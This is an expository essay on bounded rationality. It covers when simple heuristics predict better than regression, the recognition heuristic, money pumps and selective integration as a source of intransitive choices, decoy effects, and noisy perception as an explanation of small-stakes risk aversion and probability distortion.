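Simpler curves can also predict better than more flexible ones. Gigerenzer and Brighton took London's daily temperatures for the year 2000, drew random samples of 30 days, and fitted polynomials to them. A polynomial of higher degree can bend more often, so it can pass closer to the 30 points. The fit kept improving as the degree rose, but predictions for other days were best at degree 4 and then got worse, because the extra bends fitted chance variation in the sample, which is called overfitting. They also tested an invented location where the true curve had degree 3. A degree-2 curve predicted better than a degree-10 curve, even though only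 the degree-10 curve could match the true shape.

Tallying requires estimating only the direction in which each cue points, not its weight. Take-the-best also needs the order of the cues, but it ignores the overlap between them. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a test of whether ignoring the overlap helps, in which the task was to say which of two German cities is larger. Nine cues can be ordered in 362,880 ways. The order that did best on half of the 83 cities did worse on the other half than ordering the cues by validity.

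This explanation implies that the advantage of heuristics should shrink as samples grow. Parpart, Jones and Love found this in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), when they reanalysed the house-price data from the contest. Take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training comparisons but worse after 100.

Şimşek and Buckmann, in *Learning From Small Samples* (2015), compared the methods on 63 data sets. When they trained each method on half of the objects, logistic regression (a form of regression for either-or outcomes) was right 74.7% of the time, a decision-tree program 74.6%, take-the-best 74.3%, the single best cue alone 73.4% and tallying 72.5%. The less-is-more effect had disappeared, although the heuristics were only slightly less accurate. With very few training examples, tallying was clearly the best.

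Şimşek and Buckmann also worked out why a heuristic needs so few examples. Suppose a cue is right 80% of the time, but the agent doesn't know whether a high value is a good sign or a bad one. After one example, the agent has an 80% chance of getting the direction right, so the chance that its next decision is right is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. After three examples it is right 74% of the time. The most it could achieve with this cue is 80%.

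### Heuristics as very strong priors

Ana and Ben could both do better by combining their methods. Suppose the averages of similar clinics typically differ from 110 by about 10, as this one does. After one Monday, Ana should move a tenth of the way from 110 towards the number she saw, so if she saw 130 she would predict 112. Her bias and variance are then both 9, so her error before noise is 9² + 9 = 90. Ben's is 100, and trusting the single Monday completely gives 900. After nine Mondays, she should move halfway from 110 to their average, which gives an error of 50, compared with 100 for predicting either 110 or the average itself.

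Bayes' rule gives the same mixture. An agent's prior is what it believes before seeing the data, and the more certain the agent is, the less the data should change its beliefs. An agent that was completely sure that the average was 110 would have an infinitely strong prior and would predict 110 whatever the records contained, as Ben does. Parpart and colleagues proved a similar result for tallying and take-the-best.

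For tallying, they began with ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large weights:

ŵ = argmin over w of { ‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖² }

Here y stands for the known outcomes, X for the cues and w for the weights. The first term measures how badly the weighted cues match the outcomes, and the second grows with the size of the weights. If θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ is equivalent to a stronger prior belief that the weights are close to zero.

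Parpart and colleagues then assumed that the agent already knows which way each cue points. The prior for each weight is therefore half of a bell curve, starting at zero, and its width η gets smaller as the prior gets stronger. When η is tiny, the data can hardly move the weights, so each stays close to the average of its half-curve, about 0.8η. The weights all shrink towards zero, but they also become equal. Only their relative sizes matter when comparing two objects, so an agent with equal weights can just count the cues that favour each one, which is called tallying.

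Parpart and colleagues used a different prior to model take-the-best. As this prior gets stronger, the agent takes less account of the overlap between cues. In the limit of an infinitely strong prior, each cue's weight w depends only on its own validity v, by the formula w = 2v − 1. A cue that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.8, and one that is right half the time gets zero. If the agent then follows only the cue that gives the strongest signal, it always makes the same choice as take-the-best.

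This second proof is less satisfying than the first. The rule of following only one cue does not come from the prior, so Parpart and colleagues had to add it. They also acknowledge that the model is misspecified, because it treats several copies of one outcome as separate outcomes.

They tested both models on the 20 data sets from the contest, using samples of 10, 20 and 115 comparisons and about 20 different strengths of prior. In the first model, where the agent knows the direction of every cue, a prior of medium strength did best on all 20 data sets at every sample size. Tallying did worse than regression in this model, which suggests that much of regression's poor performance with small samples comes from getting the direction of some cues wrong.

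In the second model, the agent had to learn the directions. The less-is-more effects reappeared. With 10 or 20 training comparisons, tallying beat regression on 11 of the 20 data sets and take-the-best beat it on 18. But a medium prior still beat tallying on all 20. Parpart and colleagues claim in their main text that a medium prior also beat take-the-best on all 20, but their appendix says only that the best prior was "usually" in the middle.

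They conclude that discarding information is never optimal when computation is unlimited. If an agent's prior is right, more data can't make its predictions worse on average. Data make predictions worse when a method gives them too much weight, as ordinary regression does because it effectively has no prior. Discarding the data prevents this, but giving them less weight does too, and still lets the agent learn from them. Tallying would be ideal only for an agent certain that all the cues were equally useful.

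### What is left of the claim

Gigerenzer and Brighton knew that ridge regression could beat ordinary regression by accepting some bias, so they would agree with much of this argument. Their finding that simple rules can predict better than regression still stands, as does their explanation. But an agent with unlimited computation could still gain from a more complex method if that method had a better prior, and they were wrong to suggest otherwise.

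In practice, it is hard to know which prior to use. Ana did well because she knew how much similar clinics tend to differ. If she had moved her estimate halfway towards the one number she saw, her error before noise would have been 250, compared with 100 for Ben. Moving more than a fifth of the way would have been worse than ignoring the records. An agent that doesn't know how much to trust its data may therefore do better by ignoring them, even if it has unlimited computing power.

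The simulations don't show how an agent would find the best prior strength. Parpart and colleagues compared strengths by their performance on the test pairs, but an agent has to pick one before the test. This makes the medium priors look somewhat better than they would be in use. However, the best strength for each data set was roughly the same whatever the sample size, so an agent that had found it once could reuse it on similar problems.

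Good priors seem hard to find in investing. Harry Markowitz won the Nobel prize in economics for showing how to divide money between investments to get the best balance of risk and return, but he divided his own retirement savings equally. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a study by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal that compared equal shares with 14 optimising models, some of them Bayesian, on seven investment problems. Each model learned from ten years of stock data, but none consistently earned better returns than equal shares. Some mixture of the data and a sensible prior would presumably do better, but an investor would have to know which mixture.

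Ignoring information can't beat the ideal benchmark, but it may be the best feasible strategy for an agent with little data and a poor idea of how reliable the data are.

### Recognising only some of the names

Knowing less can also make judgments more accurate. In *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked roughly a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. All the Germans correctly chose San Diego, but only about two thirds of the Americans did. The Germans had all heard of San Diego, but about half had never heard of San Antonio. Goldstein and Gigerenzer proposed that people use the recognition heuristic, inferring that if they recognise only one of two objects, it has the higher value. This works for cities because newspapers mention large ones more often.

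Suppose a student recognises n cities out of N and has to pick the larger city in every possible pair. The proportion she gets right is:

f(n) = 2 (n/N) ((N − n)/(N − 1)) α + ((N − n)/N) ((N − n − 1)/(N − 1)) ½ + (n/N) ((n − 1)/(N − 1)) β

The first term covers pairs in which she recognises only one city, and recognition validity, α, is how often that city is the larger one. The second term covers pairs in which she recognises neither and has to guess. The third covers pairs in which she recognises both, and knowledge validity, β, is how often she then chooses correctly.

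Suppose there are 100 cities, and the student is right 80% of the time when she recognises only one city in a pair (α = 0.8) and 60% of the time when she recognises both (β = 0.6). If she recognises 50 cities, she recognises exactly one city in 2,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs and gets 2,000 of those right. She recognises neither city in 1,225 pairs and gets half of those right, and she recognises both in another 1,225 and gets 735 right. Altogether she is right about 68% of the time. If she recognised all 100 cities, she could never use the heuristic and would be right only 60% of the time. Goldstein and Gigerenzer proved that a less-is-more effect always occurs when α is greater than β and neither changes as she learns more names.

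This is compatible with Good's theorem, because a student who learns the other 50 names loses a useful cue. If she could remember which names she had known before she began to study, she could still use recognition on the 2,500 mixed pairs and use her knowledge on all the others instead of guessing. She would then be right about 70% of the time.

People do seem to rely on recognition. Goldstein and Gigerenzer gave 22 Chicago students pairs of German cities, and when the students recognised only one, they chose it 90% of the time on average. But this doesn't establish that people who know less do better overall. Lee (2015), in *Evidence for and against a simple interpretation of the less-is-more effect*, tested 225 Californian students on cities in Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States. When they recognised only one city, they were about ten times as likely to choose it as the other.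 Those choices were right 74% of the time, compared with 64% when they recognised both.

This pattern should have produced a less-is-more effect, but Lee did not find one when comparing individuals. Students who recognised a moderate number of cities were no more accurate than those who recognised most of them. Accuracy rose slowly with the number of cities a student recognised, and the data favoured this steady rise over a peak in the middle by at least 15 to 1.

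The likely reason is that recognition was most accurate for students who recognised almost none or almost all of the cities, and less accurate for those in between, who used it most. Smithson (2010), in *When less is more in the recognition heuristic*, had already argued that α and β do not generally stay constant as people learn more names. Katsikopoulos (2010), in *The less-is-more effect*, predicted that the effect would be common but small on average, and criticised the methods of the existing tests. A small effect would be easy to miss, so Lee's result doesn't rule it out. But the results from the 22 Chicago students are evidence only that people use the heuristic.

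Most of this research uses tasks like comparing the sizes of cities. *A Generative View of Rationality and Growing Awareness* (2022) questions whether the results carry over to situations where it is much less clear which cues matter. For example, the woman choosing between 28 health plans may recognise only a few of the insurers, but that could be because they advertise more.

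## Can inconsistent preferences earn more than consistent ones?

Tallying and take-the-best ignore information, but they still put options in a consistent order. Other ways of ignoring information can leave an agent preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The classic objection is that such preferences cost money. Some psychologists and neuroscientists reply that the process that produces them can earn more than it loses, because brains make random errors while adding up evidence.

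### The money pump

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a professor in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000 a year (contract A). The alternatives are an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in title is worth more to him than $500. But he prefers C to A, because C pays so much more.

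The dean offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and charges $20 each time. As in the earlier example with health plans, the professor accepts every swap. He ends up with A again but $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

The argument assumes that the professor will pay at least a little for what he prefers, that his preferences stay the same throughout, and that he cares only about the outcome, not how he reached it. It also assumes that at each point he chooses by comparing the options still open to him. He must also know in advance which offers are coming, because losing money to someone who knows more than you is not a sign of irrationality.

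The last premise causes trouble for the simple version. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty describes the usual reply, that the victim can see the exploitation coming. If the professor knows about all three offers, he can work backwards. He would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave him with A and $60 less. He would rather stop at C, so he refuses the second offer. He has paid $20 for a contract he prefers to A, and nobody has exploited him.

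But the dean can change the offers to get money even from a professor who thinks ahead. Suppose the dean makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as the professor accepts one. The first is to keep A for $20, the second is to swap A for B for free, and the third is to swap A for C for free. The professor knows he would accept the third offer, and he prefers B to C, so he would accept the second. Refusing the first offer therefore means getting B, and he would rather pay $20 and have A. So he pays, although he could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

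He could avoid the loss by sticking to a plan to refuse all three offers, but then he would have to turn down C at the end while still preferring it to A. Gustafsson rejects this solution. If Gustafsson is right, anyone with cyclic preferences could lose money to a dealer who knew those preferences and controlled the offers. We would still need to know how often people meet such dealers, and whether the habits that produce the cycle are worth having for other reasons.

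### Discounting the loser of each comparison

Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, proposed one such habit, which they call selective integration. The agent compares two options one attribute at a time and keeps a running total for each. On each attribute, the higher value counts in full and the lower value loses a fraction w. In slightly simplified notation, the total for option A after attribute t is:

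Y_A(t) = (1 − λ) Y_A(t − 1) + I_A(t) + late noise

I_A(t) = X_A(t) if A has the higher value, and (1 − w) X_A(t) if it has the lower one

X_A(t) is A's value on the attribute, and λ is the share of the total that fades at each step, so recent attributes count more. Late noise is random error that enters while the agent adds up the values, after perceiving them. Early noise is random error in the values themselves, before the agent compares them.

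Suppose there is no noise or fading, and the agent chooses between A = (1, 2, 3), B = (3, 1, 2) and C = (2, 3, 1). Each option has a total of 6, so an agent that counted everything would be indifferent. With w = 0.5, the agent halves the lower value on each attribute:

| Comparison | First option | Second option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.5 + 2 + 3 = 5.5 | 3 + 0.5 + 1 = 4.5 | A |
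| B against C | 3 + 0.5 + 2 = 5.5 | 1 + 3 + 0.5 = 4.5 | B |
| C against A | 2 + 3 + 0.5 = 5.5 | 0.5 + 1 + 3 = 4.5 | C |

Each option is slightly better than the next on two attributes and much worse on one, so the agent discounts only one of its values and prefers it. The preferred option always leads by 2w, so any discount w above zero produces a cycle.

The same discount can make the agent choose a worse option. If B were 0.4 better on every attribute, its total would be 7.2, against 6 for A. After the discount B would score 5.3 and A would still score 5.5, so the agent would pick A.

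### Why the discount can still pay

An option worth (7, 6, 3) beats one worth (5, 5, 5) by 16 to 15, but an agent that makes errors of several points while adding could easily choose the wrong one. If it first halves the lower value on each attribute, the totals become 14.5 and 10. The adding errors are no larger than before, so they are much less likely to reverse the result.

Sometimes the discount leads to the worse choice. An option worth (8, 4, 4) is also one point better than (5, 5, 5), but it loses by 12 to 12.5 after the lower value on each attribute is halved. The discount helps if better options usually win on more attributes, as they tend to when each option's values vary at random around a different average.

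Tsetsos and colleagues simulated choices of this kind. Each option had 12 values, drawn with a mean of 100 for the better option and 95 for the worse one, and a standard deviation of 10. They ran a million trials for every combination of w and late noise. The best policy without late noise was to count everything, and the best w increased as late noise rose.

The size of the benefit follows from their settings. The table gives approximate accuracy for an agent that counts everything and for one that halves the lower value:

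| | No late noise | Late noise of 15 at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Counts everything (w = 0) | 89% | 75% |
| Halves the lower value (w = 0.5) | 86% | 84% |

The discount slightly lowers accuracy when the agent adds up the values perfectly, but recovers most of the accuracy lost when it adds them up imperfectly. In a second simulation, the best w fell as early noise, meaning noise in the values, increased. When the values are less reliable, an option more often wins on an attribute by luck, so the agent gains less by favouring the winner.

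An agent could also protect itself against late noise by turning up both values equally, which would keep its preferences perfectly transitive. Tsetsos and colleagues concede that this might work better than selective integration if the brain could do it strongly enough. In their simulation, doubling both values would give the same 84% as halving the lower one, and tripling both would give about 86%. They set the option aside because neural activity uses energy and has an upper limit, whereas discounting the lower value reduces activity. This assumption is reasonable, but their conclusion depends on it. Selective integration can be the best policy for an agent that can't amplify its signals much further, though it still falls short of the 89% that an agent without late noise would achieve.

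### Four experiments with bars

Tsetsos and colleagues tested 93 people in four experiments. Participants watched two side-by-side streams of bars, described as two job candidates' scores, and were asked to pick the candidate with the higher average. They earned £8 an hour and could win a £15 bonus for accuracy. The last column shows how strongly participants' estimated late noise correlated with their estimated discount.

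| Experiment | People | What they saw | Correlation of late noise and w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | Nine pairs of bars, 0.4 seconds each | 0.63 |
| 2 | 17 | Twelve pairs, at 0.4 or 1 second each | 0.80 |
| 3 | 27 | Six or twelve pairs | 0.52 |
| 4 | 21 | Three pairs, labelled intelligence, motivation and experience | 0.81 |

In some trials of the first experiment, the two streams contained the same nine heights in different orders, so neither choice was correct, but one stream had the taller bar in six of the nine pairs. People chose that stream 61%, 63% and 62% of the time in the three comparisons of the cycle, and 17 of the 28 people chose it significantly more than half the time.

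People could favour frequent winners because they count wins. But when the researchers made every bar in the frequently losing stream 6 pixels taller, people noticed and chose it more often. They were also 23 percentage points more accurate when the better stream was the more variable one. Selective integration predicts this, because halving a low number loses less than halving a middling one. For example, if one stream shows 20 then 10 and the other shows 15 twice, halving the lower value at each step gives totals of 25 and 22.5, whereas counting wins gives a tie. Theories in which the brain rescales each pair of values to make efficient use of its limited range can also explain why people favour frequent winners, but not why they favour variable streams.

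The second and third experiments tested whether people discount because they are short of time or information. Slowing the display to one pair per second left the preference for frequent winners about as strong as before, and doubling the number of pairs from six to twelve made it stronger. Tsetsos and colleagues therefore reject the idea that the preference comes from a simple shortage of resources. These results count against the idea that people discount only when they are rushed, but one second per pair is still quick, so the experiments don't rule out an effect of time at longer intervals. Late noise also limits precision, so someone who discounts because of it is still a bounded agent.

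### Are the preferences really intransitive?

People don't always make the same choice when offered the same options, so researchers need a version of transitivity that applies to how often people choose each option. The usual one is weak stochastic transitivity. If someone picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they should pick A over C at least half the time.

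The fourth experiment tested this in individuals. Each participant had one set of three candidates, and nearly all of them made each comparison 162 times. Eleven of the 21 broke the rule significantly. The participant with the clearest violation chose A over B 80% of the time, B over C 81% of the time, and A over C only 18% of the time. One of the 11 had the opposite cycle of preferences, apparently swayed by the single large difference instead of the two small ones. The other ten broke the rule in the way selective integration predicts.

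But someone can break weak stochastic transitivity without having intransitive preferences. Tsetsos and colleagues give the example of a diner whose ranking is consistent on any one day but changes from day to day. On Mondays the order is meat, fish, salad. On Wednesdays it is fish, salad, meat, and on Fridays it is salad, meat, fish. Over many weeks, the diner picks meat over fish, fish over salad, and salad over meat, each two thirds of the time.

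A stricter test called the triangle inequality rules out this explanation. For anyone who has a consistent ranking at each moment, however often it changes:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The diner scores exactly 1, and only three of the 21 participants scored significantly higher. Eight others also broke weak stochastic transitivity, but their choices alone can't rule out a consistent ranking that changed over time.

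Tsetsos and colleagues reply that the test is too conservative, because noise pulls everyone's percentages towards 50% and hides real cycles. The only thing they found in their task that could make rankings change from trial to trial was that people gave more weight to the last pair of bars, and the order of the pairs varied. They simulated people who did this but did not discount the lower values. Even with the settings of the two participants most affected, only 3.2% and 0.15% of simulated sessions broke the rule significantly, which is no more than chance would produce, so changing rankings are an unlikely explanation. Still, the case for true intransitivity is much stronger for three people than for 11.

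The reason to think these choices help people earn more is that those with more late noise (noisier addition) seemed to discount more, as they should according to the simulation. The estimation method did not create this correlation by itself, since it produced almost none (0.03) when the researchers applied it to simulated people whose noise and discount were unrelated. However, a correlation across people doesn't establish that anyone adjusts the discount to suit their noise. Both estimates also assume that selective integration roughly describes what people do.

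### Later tests of the mechanism

The first problem with that description came from one of the theory's own proponents. In selective integration, the same w makes people prefer both frequent winners and variable streams, so people with a stronger preference for one should have a stronger preference for the other. In *The Dynamics of Selective Integration during Rapid Experiential Decisions*, Tsetsos (2017) reanalysed the data from the 93 participants and found a correlation of 0.000 between the two preferences. The preference for variable streams was also much stronger than the theory predicted. A new experiment, in which 25 people compared streams of numbers, again found no correlation.

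Tsetsos kept the basic idea but had the two values inhibit each other, so the size of the discount depends on how large they are and how far apart. One version of this revised model best described 48% of the participants in the new experiment, compared with 28% for the original model.

There is also some evidence from brain activity. Luyckx, Spitzer and colleagues (2019), in *Selective integration during sequential sampling in posterior neural signals*, recorded electrical signals from the scalps of 15 people while they compared streams of bars. Participants picked the higher stream in one session and the lower one in another, so the researchers could separate a bar's height from its value as evidence. As predicted, signals at the back of the head tracked the winning value more steeply than the losing one. The researchers compared selective integration only with an unbiased model, so the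 result supports unequal weighting in general more than selective integration in particular.

*Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons* (Mezzadri and Woodford, 2026) poses the most serious challenge. Participants saw seven pairs of numbers and judged which side had the higher average. The same two sets of numbers appeared in different pairings. In one arrangement, each number was paired with one of similar size, while in the others, many were paired with much larger or smaller ones. Participants were right 74% of the time with similar pairs and 52 to 53% with the others, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

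The correct answer was the same however the numbers were paired, so people can't have been working out the value of each side separately. This supports the general idea behind selective integration. But when Mezzadri and Woodford fitted several models to the 106 people they analysed, selective integration was not the best fit for any of them. On average it fitted slightly worse than a simple model that adds up the differences with some noise.

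The model that fitted most people best raised each difference to a power β before adding them up. If β is below 1, large differences count for less than they should, and the agent can still have cyclic preferences. In the earlier example, A is 2 behind B on one attribute and 1 ahead on the other two. With β = 0.5, A's score is −1.41 + 1 + 1 = 0.59, so A still beats B, and the same holds for the other pairs in the cycle. With β = 2, the score is −4 + 1 + 1 = −2, and the cycle runs the other way, like the choices of the odd participant in the fourth experiment. About half the people seemed to compress differences, and most of the rest gave slightly too much weight to large ones. Models in which dissimilar pairs produced more noise also did well, and models that combined the two ideas did best.

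These results are a problem for the claim that inconsistency helps, because the simulations showed a benefit from selective integration, and people may be doing something else. A different distortion might also protect against late noise, but someone would have to check. Mezzadri and Woodford also found that their participants would have done far better on the mismatched pairs if they could have valued each side separately as precisely as they did on the similar pairs.

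### Decoys

Preferences can also look inconsistent when an extra option changes a choice between two others. Suppose a gambler must choose between an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15. These are worth $9.96 and $10.05 on average, so the choice is difficult. Adding a 78% chance of $10 makes people more likely to choose the first gamble, which offers both a better chance and a larger prize than the new one. Adding a 62% chance of $13 instead makes them more likely to choose the second. The extra gamble is called a decoy, and hardly anyone chooses it. Researchers have found decoy effects in people's choices of beer, cars and political candidates, and also in birds, bees and single-celled organisms.

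The decoy effect violates the norm that irrelevant options should not change a choice. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) argue in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* that the decoy is relevant to an agent that calculates imprecisely.

Suppose three gambles, A, B and D, have values drawn at random between $0 and $20. You can see that B beats D on both probability and prize, but you can't work out how A compares with either. A is worth $10 on average, while B is worth $13.33 because it is the better of two random draws, so you should choose B. If you could instead see only that A beats D, you should choose A. D affects your choice because comparing a gamble with D gives you information about that gamble's value. Someone who could calculate all three values exactly would learn nothing from D and would ignore it.

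In the model by Howes and colleagues, an agent calculates the expected value of each gamble with some error. It also compares the gambles' probabilities and prizes, sometimes getting the order wrong. It then picks the option with the highest expected value given both sources of information. This agent shows decoy effects, and it earns more on average than an agent that relies on its calculations alone. For an earlier study of gambles, the model predicted the effect in the three conditions where people had shown it and no effect in the condition where they had not. For decoys that people can see but can't choose, its predictions matched one set of experiments but not another.

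The decoy effect seems reliable, at least for gambles. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, repeated the earlier study with 150 students and found the effect again. The pattern was nearly identical when they replaced the gambles with disaster rescue plans and the dollars with lives. The strength of the effect varied in scenarios where some features had no numbers. In the original study, people switched with the decoy in only about 15 to 20% of pairs.

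This evidence about earnings has two limits. The gambles in these experiments are worth almost the same, so choosing differently costs only a few cents, and Howes and colleagues note that the effect weakens when the gambles differ more in value. Also, D is informative in the simplified case because it is a random draw like the others. If a seller adds D to make B look good, B beating D is no longer good evidence about B, and a buyer who relies on it can lose.

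### Animals that seem to change their minds

Animals that waste food should leave fewer descendants, so biologists have asked whether natural selection could favour inconsistent choices. In 2009, Waksberg, Smith and Burd used a model of foraging to argue that it could. In 2014, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston argued that an animal that gathers food as fast as possible can violate transitivity and respond to irrelevant options, because the food in front of it is a clue to what will be available soon.

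For example, suppose a bird finds a nut worth 3 units of energy and a seed worth 2. It has time to eat one now and one later, and the wind will blow the seed away if the bird leaves it. If there is a 20% chance that the nut will still be there later, eating the seed first brings 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.6 units on average. Eating the nut first brings 3, so the bird should eat the nut first.

Now suppose the bird also finds a stale crust, the worst of the three foods at half a unit. The uneaten crust suggests that few other birds are around. If this raises to 60% the chance that any food left behind will survive, eating the seed first brings at least 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8 units, while eating the nut first and then the crust brings 3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 3.3. So the bird should eat the seed first, even though the seed and the nut are worth the same as before.

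The bird always does what brings it the most food, and the crust affects what that is. Its preference between nuts and seeds looks inconsistent only to an observer who records only the first item eaten and treats the crust as irrelevant. Similarly, the decoy helps the gambler by supplying information.

Selective integration is different because the agent discounts numbers it has already seen, and the result depends on which option those numbers are compared with. This makes it the best example of real inconsistency that could increase earnings, but the evidence that people behave this way is more doubtful than for the other examples.

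### Could anyone run the pump?

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched for experiments in which someone had become a money pump, meaning that others repeatedly exploited the person through their intransitive choices. They found 107 articles on the subject but no demonstration of this happening.

Arkes and colleagues found more evidence on a related inconsistency, in which people often choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one but put a higher price on the large one. A dealer can profit by selling them the ticket they price higher, swapping it for the one they prefer, and buying that one back for less. Arkes and colleagues found 1,036 articles on such reversals, but only four tested whether people lost money. In one of the four, the reversal rate started at 33%, halved after three rounds with a dealer, and was below 5% after the ninth. In another,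 a group's reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three transactions. In a third, people made as many reversals as before, but each cost them 39% less.

People usually learn when a dealer repeatedly takes their money in front of them. But the experiments showing this are about prices, and people who give less weight to the losing value may find their mistake harder to notice, because each swap looks like an improvement to them. The lack of demonstrations is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because few researchers seem to have attempted one.

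The percentages from the bar experiments suggest how well a money pump would work. Someone who picks the frequent winner 62% of the time would accept three swaps in a row about one time in four. The most cyclic participant in the fourth experiment would do so about half the time. Participants paid nothing to choose, and a fee would put some people off. A dealer could repeat each offer until the person accepted, but the person could stop the pump by remembering what they had just given up and refusing to pay to get it back. That takes much less effort than making all their preferences consistent.

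Losses from being pumped also have to be weighed against what the habit earns. In the simulation with strong late noise, halving the lower value raised accuracy from 75% to 84%. If each right choice pays $1, that is worth about 9 cents a choice. A dealer who charged 10 cents a swap would take 30 cents each time the agent went round the cycle, so the agent would have to complete a cycle about once every three or four choices to lose the whole gain. If the agent had no late noise, halving the lower value would cost it two or three cents a choice even without a dealer.

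## Can distorted values and probabilities be the best use of limited precision?

Selective integration may protect an agent that makes errors while adding up. An agent can also make errors earlier, when it reads or recalls a quantity. If its readings are imprecise, it does better on average by adjusting each one towards the usual value, and this adjustment could explain some well-known oddities in how people treat risk.

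### Pulling each reading towards the usual

Suppose a clerk guesses the weight of parcels by lifting them. Parcels weigh 10 kg on average, with a standard deviation of 2 kg, and the clerk's sense of weight has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 kg. If a parcel feels like 14 kg, the clerk should guess a bit less, because there are more 13 kg parcels that feel too heavy than 15 kg parcels that feel too light. When weights and errors both follow bell curves, the best guess is:

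estimate = m + β (r − m), where β = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

Here r is the reading, m is the usual value, σ is the spread of the true values and ν is the spread of the errors. The clerk's β is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, so the best guess is 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 13.2 kg. Guessing this way cuts the average squared error from 1 to 0.8. The same formula gives Ana's rule for predicting patients, which moved her a tenth of the way towards the one number she had seen.

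These guesses are biased. Parcels that weigh 14 kg get an average guess of 13.2 kg, and parcels that weigh 6 kg get 6.8 kg. Training the clerk out of this bias would make the guesses worse overall.

The formula also determines how much bias is justified. Someone whose readings are noisier should shrink them more, and someone with perfect readings should not shrink them at all. If a person's bias is unrelated to how noisy their judgments are, or is much larger than the noise warrants, it is probably a mistake.

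### Turning down good small bets

In 1951, Mosteller and Nogee repeatedly asked people whether they would give up 5 cents for a 50% chance of a larger prize. A 10-cent prize would make the bet fair, but one participant accepted only half the time when the prize was about 10.7 cents.

The usual economic explanation for such caution, that each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more, can't account for caution over a few cents. If this participant's utility were the logarithm of wealth, a common assumption, demanding 10.7 cents would make sense only for someone who owned about 41 cents in total. In 2000, Matthew Rabin made the general point that a utility function curved enough to explain such refusals would also make people turn down extremely favourable large bets.

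Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, proposed that people are really trying to earn as much as they can, but judge the amounts imprecisely. The argument has four steps:

1. The brain represents each amount by its logarithm plus a random error, so errors are proportional to the amount.
2. The agent pulls both the prize X and the certain amount C towards the usual amount.
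3. This makes them seem closer together. If β is 0.93, a prize twice as large as C seems on average only 1.91 times as large.
4. Half of 1.91 is less than 1, so a fair bet seems to be a bad one and the agent usually refuses it.

If p is the chance of winning, the agent accepts half the time when:

X / C = (1/p)^(1/β)

Khaw and colleagues matched this participant's choices fairly well with σ = 0.26 and ν = 0.07. Those values give a β of about 0.93 and a break-even prize of about 10.5 cents. Because only the ratio of the amounts matters, the agent would want the same 5% premium on a $50 bet.

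Shrinkage has the opposite effect on losses. Given a choice between a certain loss of $5 and a 50% chance of losing $10.20, the same agent would usually gamble because it underestimates the larger loss, even though the gamble loses $5.10 on average. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found this switch from caution over gains to risk-taking over losses in 1979 and called it the reflection effect.

Khaw and colleagues accept that nobody confuses a printed $20 with $22. But they point to evidence that the brain also holds a rough sense of a number's size, which people use for quick comparisons. For example, when people estimate prices from memory, the spread of their estimates grows in proportion to the price.

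To test whether only the ratio of the two amounts matters, Khaw and colleagues offered 20 Columbia University students a certain amount between $5.55 and $31.40 or a 58% chance of a larger one. Each student made several hundred choices. After allowing for its greater simplicity, a model in which only the ratio mattered described 19 of the 20 students better than a model with a separate curve for each certain amount. The ratio model fit worst at $31.40. In an earlier experiment by Holt and Laury, with real prizes of hundreds of dollars, people became more cautious as the stakes rose. Khaw and colleagues suggest that the ordinary effect of wealth may start to matter at that scale.

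Other studies link the caution to noise more directly. Garcia and co-workers found that people who judged numbers less precisely in a separate task chose more randomly between gambles and were more risk-averse. Gerhardt and co-workers made people more risk-averse by giving them something else to think about at the same time. A simple preference for safety would not predict either result.

It is less clear that people are cautious by the right amount. The prizes in the 1951 trials had a spread of 0.34, while the fitted σ implies 0.26. An agent that had learned the true spread would want a premium of only about 3%, but this participant wanted 7%. The participant could also have noticed that half of 10.7 is more than 5. Khaw and colleagues chose awkward numbers such as 58% and $7.85 to discourage exact arithmetic, so their theory is about people who go by feel. Going by feel is sensible when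 little is at stake, as it is here, where refusing a 50% chance of 10.4 cents costs a fifth of a cent on average.

### Overweighting small probabilities

People also tend to treat unlikely events as likelier than they are, and nearly certain events as less certain. Shrinkage could explain this too. If someone reads probabilities with noise and pulls them towards 50%, with β = 0.8, then 10% becomes 18% and 90% becomes 82%. *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making* (Woodford, 2022) describes an experiment by Enke and Graeber that supports this account. The distortion grew when they presented the odds in a more complicated form, which should have made people's readings noisier.

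Steiner and Stewart (2016), in *Perceiving Prospects Properly*, gave a different reason for the same distortion. Suppose a forager can stay at home and get 8.8 units of food, or hunt and get 10 units with probability p and nothing otherwise. Hunting is worthwhile if p is above 88%. On three days out of four p is 85%, and on the fourth it is 90%. One part of the forager's brain estimates p, and the estimate is equally likely to be five percentage points too high or too low. Another part takes this estimate at face value and decides whether to hunt.

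An 85% day feels like 80% or 90%, and a 90% day feels like 85% or 95%. The forager therefore hunts on half the days of each kind. His estimates are right on average, but he hunts only when they are five points too high. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often whoever most overestimated the prize. The forager gets about 0.09 units a day less than if he never hunted.

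Now suppose the first part of his brain always reports four points less. The 85% days feel like 76% or 86%, and the 90% days feel like 81% or 91%. He hunts on half the good days and none of the bad ones, and gets 0.025 units a day more than if he never hunted. An observer would find that he treats a 90% chance of success as 86% and a 10% chance of failure as 14%.

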